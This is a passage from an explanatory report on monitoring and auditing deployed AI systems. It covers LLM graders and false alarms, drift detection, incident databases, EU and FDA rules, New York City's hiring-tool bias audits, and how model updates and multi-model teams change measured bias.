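Large-scale impacts are the hardest category to monitor, although Rao and colleagues don't rank the categories. An outage shows up in server logs, and a doctor can check a summary against a patient's notes. Large-scale impacts can affect people who never use the system, such as job seekers who compete with chatbot users. Measuring these impacts requires knowing what would have happened without the system, which logs don't record.

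A small harm to each of many people can also be impossible to see in any one case. Suppose a screening tool lowers suitable applicants' chance of an interview from 75 to 73 percent, and 10,000 of them apply. About 200 people lose an interview because of the tool, but none of them can tell that it affected them, so nobody reports it. Paeth and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, ask how an incident database could record a harm spread over thousands of people.

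There is also no obvious unit of measurement. A deployer can count wrong summaries, but "human flourishing", the phrase in NIST's definition, could mean health, income, friendship or many other things. With open-weight models, there may be nobody who can measure anything, because users run them on their own machines.

NIST deliberately limited its catalogue to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. The catalogue leaves out economic trends and other indicators of society as a whole, so a deployer could do everything it describes and still not know how its system affects people outside its own records.

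### Why most of a grader's alarms can be false

A person who spends five minutes on each summary can check about 100 a day. Many deployers therefore use a second language model to grade the output of the first. Serious errors are rare, so most of the grader's alarms may be false even if it is accurate by ordinary standards.

Suppose 0.1 percent of the hospital's summaries contain a serious error. The grader catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good summaries.

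| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No serious error | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about 8 percent of the alarms (90 of 1,089) are correct. The grader is still worth having because it lets staff find 90 of the 100 errors by reading 1,089 summaries, which takes about 91 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours. But a reviewer who sees eleven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all.

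The share of summaries that the grader flags is a bad estimate of the error rate. Here the share is 1.1 percent, eleven times the true error rate. Changes in the share can also mislead. If doctors start to write their notes in a new format and the grader then wrongly flags 1.5 percent of good summaries, the share rises to 1.6 percent. Errors would appear to have risen by almost half, although the summaries were as good as before.

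The hospital can correct the estimate by having people check a random sample:

estimate = share flagged overall + mean of (human verdict − grader verdict) in the sample

Suppose the grader flags 2.0 percent of all summaries for a milder and more common kind of mistake. Staff check 1,000 summaries at random, including ones the grader passed, and find 23 mistakes. The grader flagged only 18 of the same 1,000. Its count is too low by 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points, and adding this to 2.0 percent gives an estimate of 2.5 percent.

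The grader flagged 1.8 percent of the sample, compared with 2.0 percent of all summaries, so the sample probably contained slightly fewer mistakes than usual. The 2.3 percent that hospital staff found in the sample is therefore probably a little low, and the formula adjusts for this. The formula also gives a more precise estimate when people and the grader mostly agree. If the grader missed eight of the 23 mistakes and wrongly flagged three good summaries, the margin of error is about 0.65 percentage points either way, compared with 0.93 for the human sample alone.

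With the first grader, the correction would make the estimate less precise. That grader is wrong on about 1 percent of the summaries, ten times the share that contain serious errors, so its mistakes would far outnumber the errors the hospital wants to count. The hospital would do better to read every summary the grader flagged and check a random sample of those it passed. If it checked 3,000 passed summaries and found no serious errors, it could conclude by the 3/n rule that at most about 1 in 1,000 of the passed summaries contains one. Including the 90 errors already found, the total would be between 90 and about 190.

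All of this assumes that the human reviewers are right. The correction will miss any omissions that both they and the grader overlook. NIST lists how to balance automatic and human checking as an open question. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA contract to study one approach, in which panels of language models grade AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations. If such a panel wrongly flagged 1 percent of good reports, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

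### Detecting drift without constant false alarms

A system can get worse because the cases change, because the right answers change, or because the software does. Different tests detect these changes.

The hospital can check immediately whether its cases have changed by comparing this month's patients with the baseline on age, diagnosis and length of notes. This test needs no ground truth, but a winter rise in flu patients would set it off even if the summaries were as accurate as before. The test can also miss serious problems. In a recession, a lender may receive applications that look just like last year's from people who are now much more likely to default, and it would see the change only in their repayment records, months later.

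A deployer can check whether the software has changed by running the same set of cases through it every week. If the answers shift by more than the model's usual random variation, the provider may have replaced the model. A change in patients can't explain the shift, because the test cases stay the same.

A deployer also has to allow for the number of times it looks. Suppose the hospital tests every week whether its error rate differs from the baseline, using the usual standard that allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes all year and each week's sample is new, the chance of at least one false alarm is

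1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The hospital should expect two or three false alarms a year, and about 26 more if it also tests ten groups of patients separately.

Running each weekly test on all the data collected so far, instead of only that week's data, makes false alarms less frequent because successive tests share most of their data. But after ten equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 19 percent.

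The hospital can set a stricter standard for each test, but it will then notice real problems later. A 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each week keeps the chance of at least one false alarm in a year at about 5 percent. Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 summaries a week and the true error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent. The usual test would have about a 60 percent chance of detecting the rise in any given week, and the strict one about a 20 percent chance. The average time to detect it would increase from under two weeks to about five.

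A cumulative sum chart, long used in factories, can help detect problems sooner. It adds up each week's excess over the baseline, so several slightly bad weeks in a row trigger an alarm even if no single week would. Someone still has to decide how large a rise matters and how many false alarms staff will tolerate. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed on thresholds and on how often to test.

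### When records measure something else

Accurate records may not support the conclusions people draw from them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. For years, California required companies that tested them on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car's automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Dividing one by the other gives a single score for each company. But one company may test on quiet suburban streets and another in a crowded city centre, and the state says the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

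The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of crashes that involve automated driving, but the data don't include a matching count of miles driven. A company with more cars on the road will naturally report more crashes. Several reports can also describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash.

Kusano and colleagues used mileage data to compare crashes over 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. The comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions. It also relies on the operator's own data, so Lin and colleagues want independent researchers to repeat such work where they can. Seven million miles is too few to assess the rarest outcomes, since showing a difference in severe crashes can take hundreds of millions of miles.

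Hospitals can make the same mistake with their own records. If a log shows that a doctor clicked "reviewed" on every AI draft, the hospital knows that the doctor followed the procedure, but not whether the review caught any errors. Health Data Management reported that Schabacker made this point about X-rays, saying that a hospital can require a clinician to look at each image and still not know how often clinicians catch the mistakes that matter.

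### What incident reports can and cannot count

An incident report describes a case in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. These reports are useful because they can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. For example, a weekly check for invented diagnoses in medical summaries would not detect that the software had begun filing summaries under the wrong patient, but a nurse might notice. A single report of such an error can justify an investigation.

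Several organisations collect such reports, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria for what belongs. None of these collections can show how often AI systems fail, because the number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

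A database contains only the number on the left. Two invented systems show how badly it can mislead:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Share reported | 10% | 50% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per million uses | 100 | 4 |

System B has twice as many reports as system A, but an incident is 25 times less likely each time someone uses it.

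The share of incidents that gets reported varies enormously between kinds of harm. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Journalists cover a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but they have no story when a system wrongly rejects an applicant who has no reason to suspect an error. Companies also have little incentive to report their own failures, and there is no central body to which all of them must report. A rising number of incidents may therefore mean that systems are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that reporters have become more interested in AI.

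### What 480 incidents show about monitoring

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used reports from the AI Incident Database to try to determine whether organisations were monitoring the systems that failed. The analysis started with 1,365 records and narrowed them to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. Software then searched the reports for signs that organisations had taken the post-release steps set out in the European Union's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

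Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5 percent). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought the other 456 to light. The two groups looked very different when measured against Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires monitoring:

| | Detected internally | Detected externally |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 24 | 456 |
| At least some evidence of the monitoring in Article 72 | 87.5% | 5.3% |
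| High or moderate alignment with NIST's framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

Mumtaz and colleagues call internal monitoring a strong sign of better compliance and plausibly a cause of it. They acknowledge that 24 cases is a small number and that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

A more basic problem is that they coded compliance with Article 72 partly by how an incident came to light. Incidents detected by internal monitoring therefore tended to count as evidence of monitoring, almost by definition. This must account for much of the gap between 87.5 and 5.3 percent, and the comparison can't show that monitoring improves anything else. The smaller gap on NIST's framework may be more informative, but monitoring is part of that framework too.

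The researchers also classify 77.1 percent of the incidents as non-compliant with Article 72 because the reports contain no evidence of monitoring. But a news story about a wrongful arrest or a car crash will seldom describe the manufacturer's internal quality checks, so a lack of evidence in the report does not prove a lack of monitoring. Most of these organisations also could not have broken the law, since the EU adopted it only in 2024 and has postponed its high-risk duties. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment. They were more cautious on the GDPR, recording insufficient evidence for 92.2 percent of the 219 incidents to which it applied.

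Even the finding that outsiders discovered 95 percent of the incidents is weak evidence of how well monitoring works, because successful monitoring keeps incidents out of the database. Suppose companies catch 900 of 1,000 faults internally, and nine of those 900 become public, along with 90 of the 100 faults the companies miss. Outsiders will then have discovered 90 of the 99 public incidents, or 91 percent, although the companies caught 90 percent of all faults.

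### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes tools for screening job applicants, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. Some of this data will have to come from deployers, since they see the cases. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The Act's 2024 text allows 15 days for most reports, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

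An EU amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so they should start to have practical effect on the same dates.

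The two duties depend on each other. Discrimination by a hiring tool could violate fundamental rights and therefore count as a serious incident. But the woman whom the retail chain's tool rejected can't report it, because she doesn't know how the tool treated anyone else. Someone first has to compare how the tool treats different groups, which is a task for monitoring under Article 72. A provider that collects only data on speed and server failures won't detect the discrimination, so it won't report it under Article 73.

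### Medical devices

Such duties have been in practice longer for American medical devices. Rules on reporting adverse events apply to every device, and the FDA keeps public databases of those reports and of recalls. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices with AI functions, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None of them appeared to use generative AI.

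Most AI devices on the FDA's list came to market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale but doesn't require a new trial on patients. Siontis and colleagues examined the public documents for all 903 devices on the list in August 2024 and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9 percent), as Hayes (2025) reported in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. Almost a quarter of the submissions stated that there had been no such study, and nearly a fifth didn't specify. Only 145 of the studies included information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups. A hospital that wants to check whether a device works equally well for women and men will therefore often have no baseline from the manufacturer.

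With so little evidence at clearance, faults are more likely to emerge in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. More than half of all 182 recalls were still unresolved in November 2024, including 20 open for over three years.

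It is less certain that weak evidence at clearance leads to recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) analysed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices missing information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower rate. The paper's conclusion presents the association without mentioning this uncertainty.

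Recalls share the main weakness of incident reports, which is that someone has to notice a fault first. Publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. These companies' devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can discover a fault. The analysis adjusted for clinical validation, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for how much hospitals used each device. A recall can also be a sign that monitoring worked. Faults that manufacturers correct through ordinary software updates, without calling them recalls, do not appear in the figures.

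Adverse event reports may give some early warning. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a tool that searches for such reports had about four times the recall rate of others, though the estimate ranged from 1.01 to 13.10 times. But the reports were not designed with AI in mind. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software also missed, the hospital may attribute the mistake to human error or never discover it.

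In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices after release. Its questions covered six areas, including which measures to use, where to get the data, how users affect performance and what should trigger a closer look, according to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency received more than 100 replies, which MedTech Dive summarised, and respondents who wanted monitoring tended to want others to do it.

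The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, because many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to do it. The manufacturers' group AdvaMed replied that existing quality rules were enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which do not change on their own after release, may need no special monitoring. But the FDA pointed out in its own paper that new kinds of patients, different clinical practice or new equipment can make a device less accurate, which can happen even if its software stays the same.

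Patients asked to be told when AI affects their care, and they asked for different measures. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their treatment changed. Few of these would appear in an adverse event report.

The FDA has since taken several steps, but none yet requires new monitoring of all AI devices. Congress ordered it to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after release. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper covers monitoring, among other topics, and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency's priorities for the year to September 2027 include finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to *FDA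 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The most practical step so far involves ECRI, which in August 2026 extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI errors (ECRI, 2026). It has begun to receive reports, though they will have the usual gaps. ECRI also announced in December that it had won an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. If the hospitals record every use of a device as well as its failures, the project could produce the error rates that incident reports can't. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, the data will not be complete before spring 2028.

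## What outside audits can establish, and for how long

When a company monitors its own system, outsiders usually can't check its figures. What an outside auditor can learn depends on how much of the system the company opens up, and the findings may describe a version that is no longer in use.

### What an auditor learns at each level of access

Suppose the retail chain hires an auditor to look for bias in its screening tool.

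| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether a different name on the same invented application changes the result | How the tool treats real applicants |
| Records of real decisions | Selection rates for each group and job | Whether rejected applicants would have done well |
| The model and its training data | What outcome the vendor trained it to predict, and from whose records | How recruiters use the scores |
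| The organisation | Who chose the cut-off, who can overrule the tool, what changed after the last audit | The size of any gap between groups |

An auditor who sees only outputs can still run a controlled experiment. If two applications differ only in the name and the tool keeps scoring them differently, the name is the cause. But this test would have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not among its inputs. The researchers needed patients' records to find the bias, and they needed to know what the algorithm predicted to explain it.

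The people who can see most of an AI system tend to be the least independent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who usually has which kind of access. Outside researchers and users typically have "black-box" access, which lets them try inputs and look at outputs. A trusted outside auditor may also see documents and run controlled tests ("grey-box" access). A company's own teams can inspect everything ("white-box" access), and regulators have a level of access between grey-box and white-box.

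Even complete access to a model doesn't show an auditor what people do with its scores. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) add interviews with managers, developers, users and the people a system affects, and rate each stage of the system's development against a list of good practices. They tried this on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six practitioners for their views. They consider the evidence for their method early, and they assume without testing that better procedures lead to better results. An organisation with excellent procedures could still have a biased tool, so an auditor would also need the tool's selection rates.

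### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool, as the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

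Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. These categories come from the yearly workforce reports that the EEOC has voted to end, so it may be unclear which categories an audit now has to cover.

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be a poor guide to whom an employer selects. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the retail chain, and 50 from each score above the median. The auditor would report an impact ratio of 1.0. If the chain interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 come from one group and 5 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

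The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it might then be sued under other laws. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it gives vendors no duties, even though they usually train and maintain the models. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so comparing them means searching employers' websites one at a time. Candidates can ask for a different procedure, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

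Employers also have great freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the retail chain's recruiters give the score exactly as much weight as work experience, the chain needs no audit, but a competitor that gives the same tool's score slightly more weight does.

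### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, if the report named a position, one position.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only 9 such ratios among 386. The two figures cover different reports, and the first counts audits while the second counts individual ratios. An audit with twenty ratios is included in the 53 percent even if only one of them is below 0.8.

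Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real records. The researchers could not tell what the rest used. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. An applicant cannot learn from either kind of result how the tool behaves in use.

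An audit that uses real records may still not describe the employer that posted it. The city's rule, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), allows an employer to rely in some cases on other employers' records. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling records from several employers can hide large gaps at particular ones, as it did in the pymetrics data.

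Most of the audits (83 percent) lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Group X | Group Y | Race unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Selected | 100 | 45 | Not reported |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% | |

The published impact ratio for group Y is 0.90. To see how far it could move, Gerchick and colleagues assign all the unknown applicants to one group and consider the two extremes, in which the tool rejected or selected every one of them:

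selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

For group Y, the rate is between 28 percent (45/160) and 66 percent (105/160). With group X's rate held at 50 percent, the impact ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.31. Among the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 by this calculation.

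The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they divide between groups in the same proportions as everyone else, 20 of the 60 belong to group Y, and its ratio lies between 0.75 and 1.08. On that assumption, 28 percent of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. This lower figure still assumes that the tool rejected every missing applicant in the group, so it is not an estimate of how many tools fail the test.

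Auditors could narrow these ranges by reporting one more figure, the number of unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 27 of the 60, group Y could be missing at most 33 rejected people, and its lowest possible selection rate would rise from 28 to 34 percent. The law doesn't require this figure. The city also forbids employers to fill in the missing data by inferring applicants' race or sex, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*.

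Audit results often omit the smallest groups, because an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that audits had omitted a fifth of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. Some firms drew broad conclusions despite these limits. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" its standards even where the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

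### Employers that publish nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Wright and colleagues could not tell whether any of the other employers had broken the law, and they use the term "null compliance" for cases that outsiders can't settle because there is no published audit. An employer for which they found no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. It might also have had an audit and chosen not to publish it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said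 that the law did not apply to them.

Some employers seem to hide bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers might well advise this, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

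In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city department had found one case of non-compliance in audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 potential cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the blog of DCI Consulting, which itself conducts audits under the law.

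The 17 potential violations remain unconfirmed because the department declined to investigate them fully. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But all 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither count covers employers that published none.

The department relies mostly on complaints and receives very few. The low number is weak evidence that employers obey the law, since applicants often don't know that a tool screened them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department has agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints are rare or to set up a way of finding violations nobody has reported. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires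 a separate study of how such tools affect employees.

### How long a result stays true

An audit under Local Law 144 remains valid for a year. If a hiring tool runs on another company's language model, that model may change or disappear within the year.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Language models read a start-up pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The 216 profiles differed only in the founder's name, which signalled sex and ethnic origin, and in university. Each model judged each profile 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

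Every model gave more money on average to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from less prestigious universities. The size of this premium varied considerably:

| September 2025 | September 2026 | Premium in euros | Premium in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 16,950 → 12,966 | 0.47 → 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
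| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | Mistral Large (2025) | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Mistral's premium was slightly smaller in euros with the newer model, but much larger relative to the overall variation in offers, because the newer model's offers varied much less.

By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired the models that Facchini had tested a year earlier, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was no longer available through the same service. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and version label, so Facchini sent it the same prompts again. Taken together, the nine measured effects of sex, origin and university on its responses differed significantly between the two years, but no single effect did after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The overall pattern had probably changed, but the data can't reliably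 show which effects did.

The preference in DeepSeek's new model also appeared less in how much money founders received and more in whether they received any. Among founders who received money, the premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts received would have reported a large improvement.

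Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of six firms that provide or host models. The firms promise between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, and no contract guarantees that a model will stay the same. In the two cases that allowed a comparison, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the six months stated in their policies, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or legal reasons. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but a customer who kept using the old name could easily have missed it.

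Facchini therefore proposes repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which version produced it. An employer could also run a fixed set of test applications every week, as a hospital might to detect drift, and order a new audit if the results shift by more than ordinary variation. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, and so can't say whether the model had changed.

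These findings come from one simulated investment task in a study by a single author, who developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. The 2025 records are not enough to confirm which model answered. The most stable result was a preference for elite universities, which investors might defend and Facchini doesn't call unfair. The models favoured women in all 16 runs on the main pitch, but the effects of ethnic origin were less steady in GPT-4.1. The study therefore gives little reason to expect racial bias in hiring to be equally stable.

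If the pattern holds more widely, an audit's finding about who benefits will stay accurate longer than its finding about how much. That would be a problem for any rule with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, for example, a tool could have passed last year with an impact ratio of 0.82 and fall short now at 0.78, while the employer still displayed last year's result.

### Auditing the parts and auditing the whole

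Auditors can assess each part of a system correctly and still miss bias in the whole. Suppose the retail chain screens applications with one tool and then scores video interviews with another. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for the same group, so both pass the four-fifths test. Across the two stages, the group's ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below the test's threshold of 0.8.

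When models influence one another, the result is harder to calculate. Some experimental medical systems have several language models discuss a patient before giving a joint answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, built teams of five copies of the same model and had them rate the urgency of 120 real emergency cases on a five-level scale. They tested five models in four arrangements, which determined whose answers each copy could read, and ran every case several times, changing only the patient's stated race.

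In all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent, on average, than the otherwise identical White version. The gaps were small, ranging from 0.02 of a level (equivalent to moving one patient in 50 up a level) to 0.07 (about one in 14). Wang and colleagues argue that even small gaps do harm, because emergency care is limited and patients should get it according to need.

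The paper's data show that an auditor can detect the bias and its direction in a single model by giving it both versions of each patient and comparing the answers, but can't predict the size of the gap once the models work together. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that auditing each model separately can't certify a team. For Qwen3 in one arrangement, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064 of a level, and for Mistral in another it fell from 0.056 to 0.025. These changes are uncertain because each figure rests on 360 pairs of runs, so the rise for Qwen3 amounts to a net difference of about 11 levels across all of them.

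An audit that looks at one version of a patient at a time fails much more clearly. Accuracy was almost the same for the two races, so comparing error rates would have found no problem. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. In a rerun with written reasons, the team's rating differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or hiding race from it, barely changed the gap, because the earlier ratings already reflected it.

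The researchers also report that one arrangement favoured men for scans partway through the discussion, though the final decisions did not differ by sex. They consider this hidden bias that an audit would miss, but an auditor concerned with patients' treatment would be right to give it little weight.

The 120 cases came from one emergency-department source, and the teams were research prototypes. Still, auditors should run the complete system on each version of a case and compare the final decisions. They need access only to the outputs, but these must come from the system the hospital uses. In hiring, that system would include the recruiter who reads the scores.

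### What makes an audit informative

A useful audit of the retail chain's tool might report that version 4.2 advanced 61 percent of group X and 52 percent of group Y at the cut-off the chain used. It might also report that the tool assessed 3,100 applicants for call-centre jobs between March and May 2026, and that 12 percent of them did not state their race. A reader could then tell what the auditor measured and check whether the chain still used that version. Many of the published New York audits don't allow this. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the position in 62 percent of them, and without version numbers they could not interpret changes between 2023 and 2024. Some firms had also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

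An auditor has to be free to report unfavorable findings. Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next time. Licensing auditors or letting a regulator assign them might help. The pymetrics researchers' contract gave the company no veto over their findings, which is a stronger protection than a ban on financial stakes.

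If only favourable audits are published, readers will get the wrong idea of the whole market. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. That would also reduce null compliance, since using a tool without a registered audit would be a clear violation, but it wouldn't eliminate the problem as long as employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Employers would also still fear lawsuits. Legislators could offer some legal protection to employers that publish a bad result and fix the problem, but applicants whom the tool had already rejected might then find it harder to get compensation.

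Employers, especially small ones, could reasonably object to the cost of auditing every position again after each update. Automated tests with invented applications are fairly cheap to repeat, so an employer could run them after each update and pay for a full audit only when the results change. These tests would miss problems that appear only with real applicants, so an annual audit of real decisions would still be necessary.

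Selection rates reveal nothing about how a model works, so vendors' objection that audits expose trade secrets is no reason to withhold them. For deeper tests, Gerchick and colleagues point to a proposal to let auditors run any test through a controlled connection without seeing the model's parameters. Training data is harder to handle this way, because an auditor may need to read the records to discover that the model predicts the wrong thing.

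Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because an auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Applicants may reasonably refuse to tell an employer their race. Publishing results for very small groups can also expose individuals. If only one Native Hawaiian applied for a job, everyone who knows about the application can learn from a published selection rate of zero that the tool rejected that person. The auditor could combine several years of data before publishing, but by then the employer may have changed the tool.

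## Building impact studies into deployment

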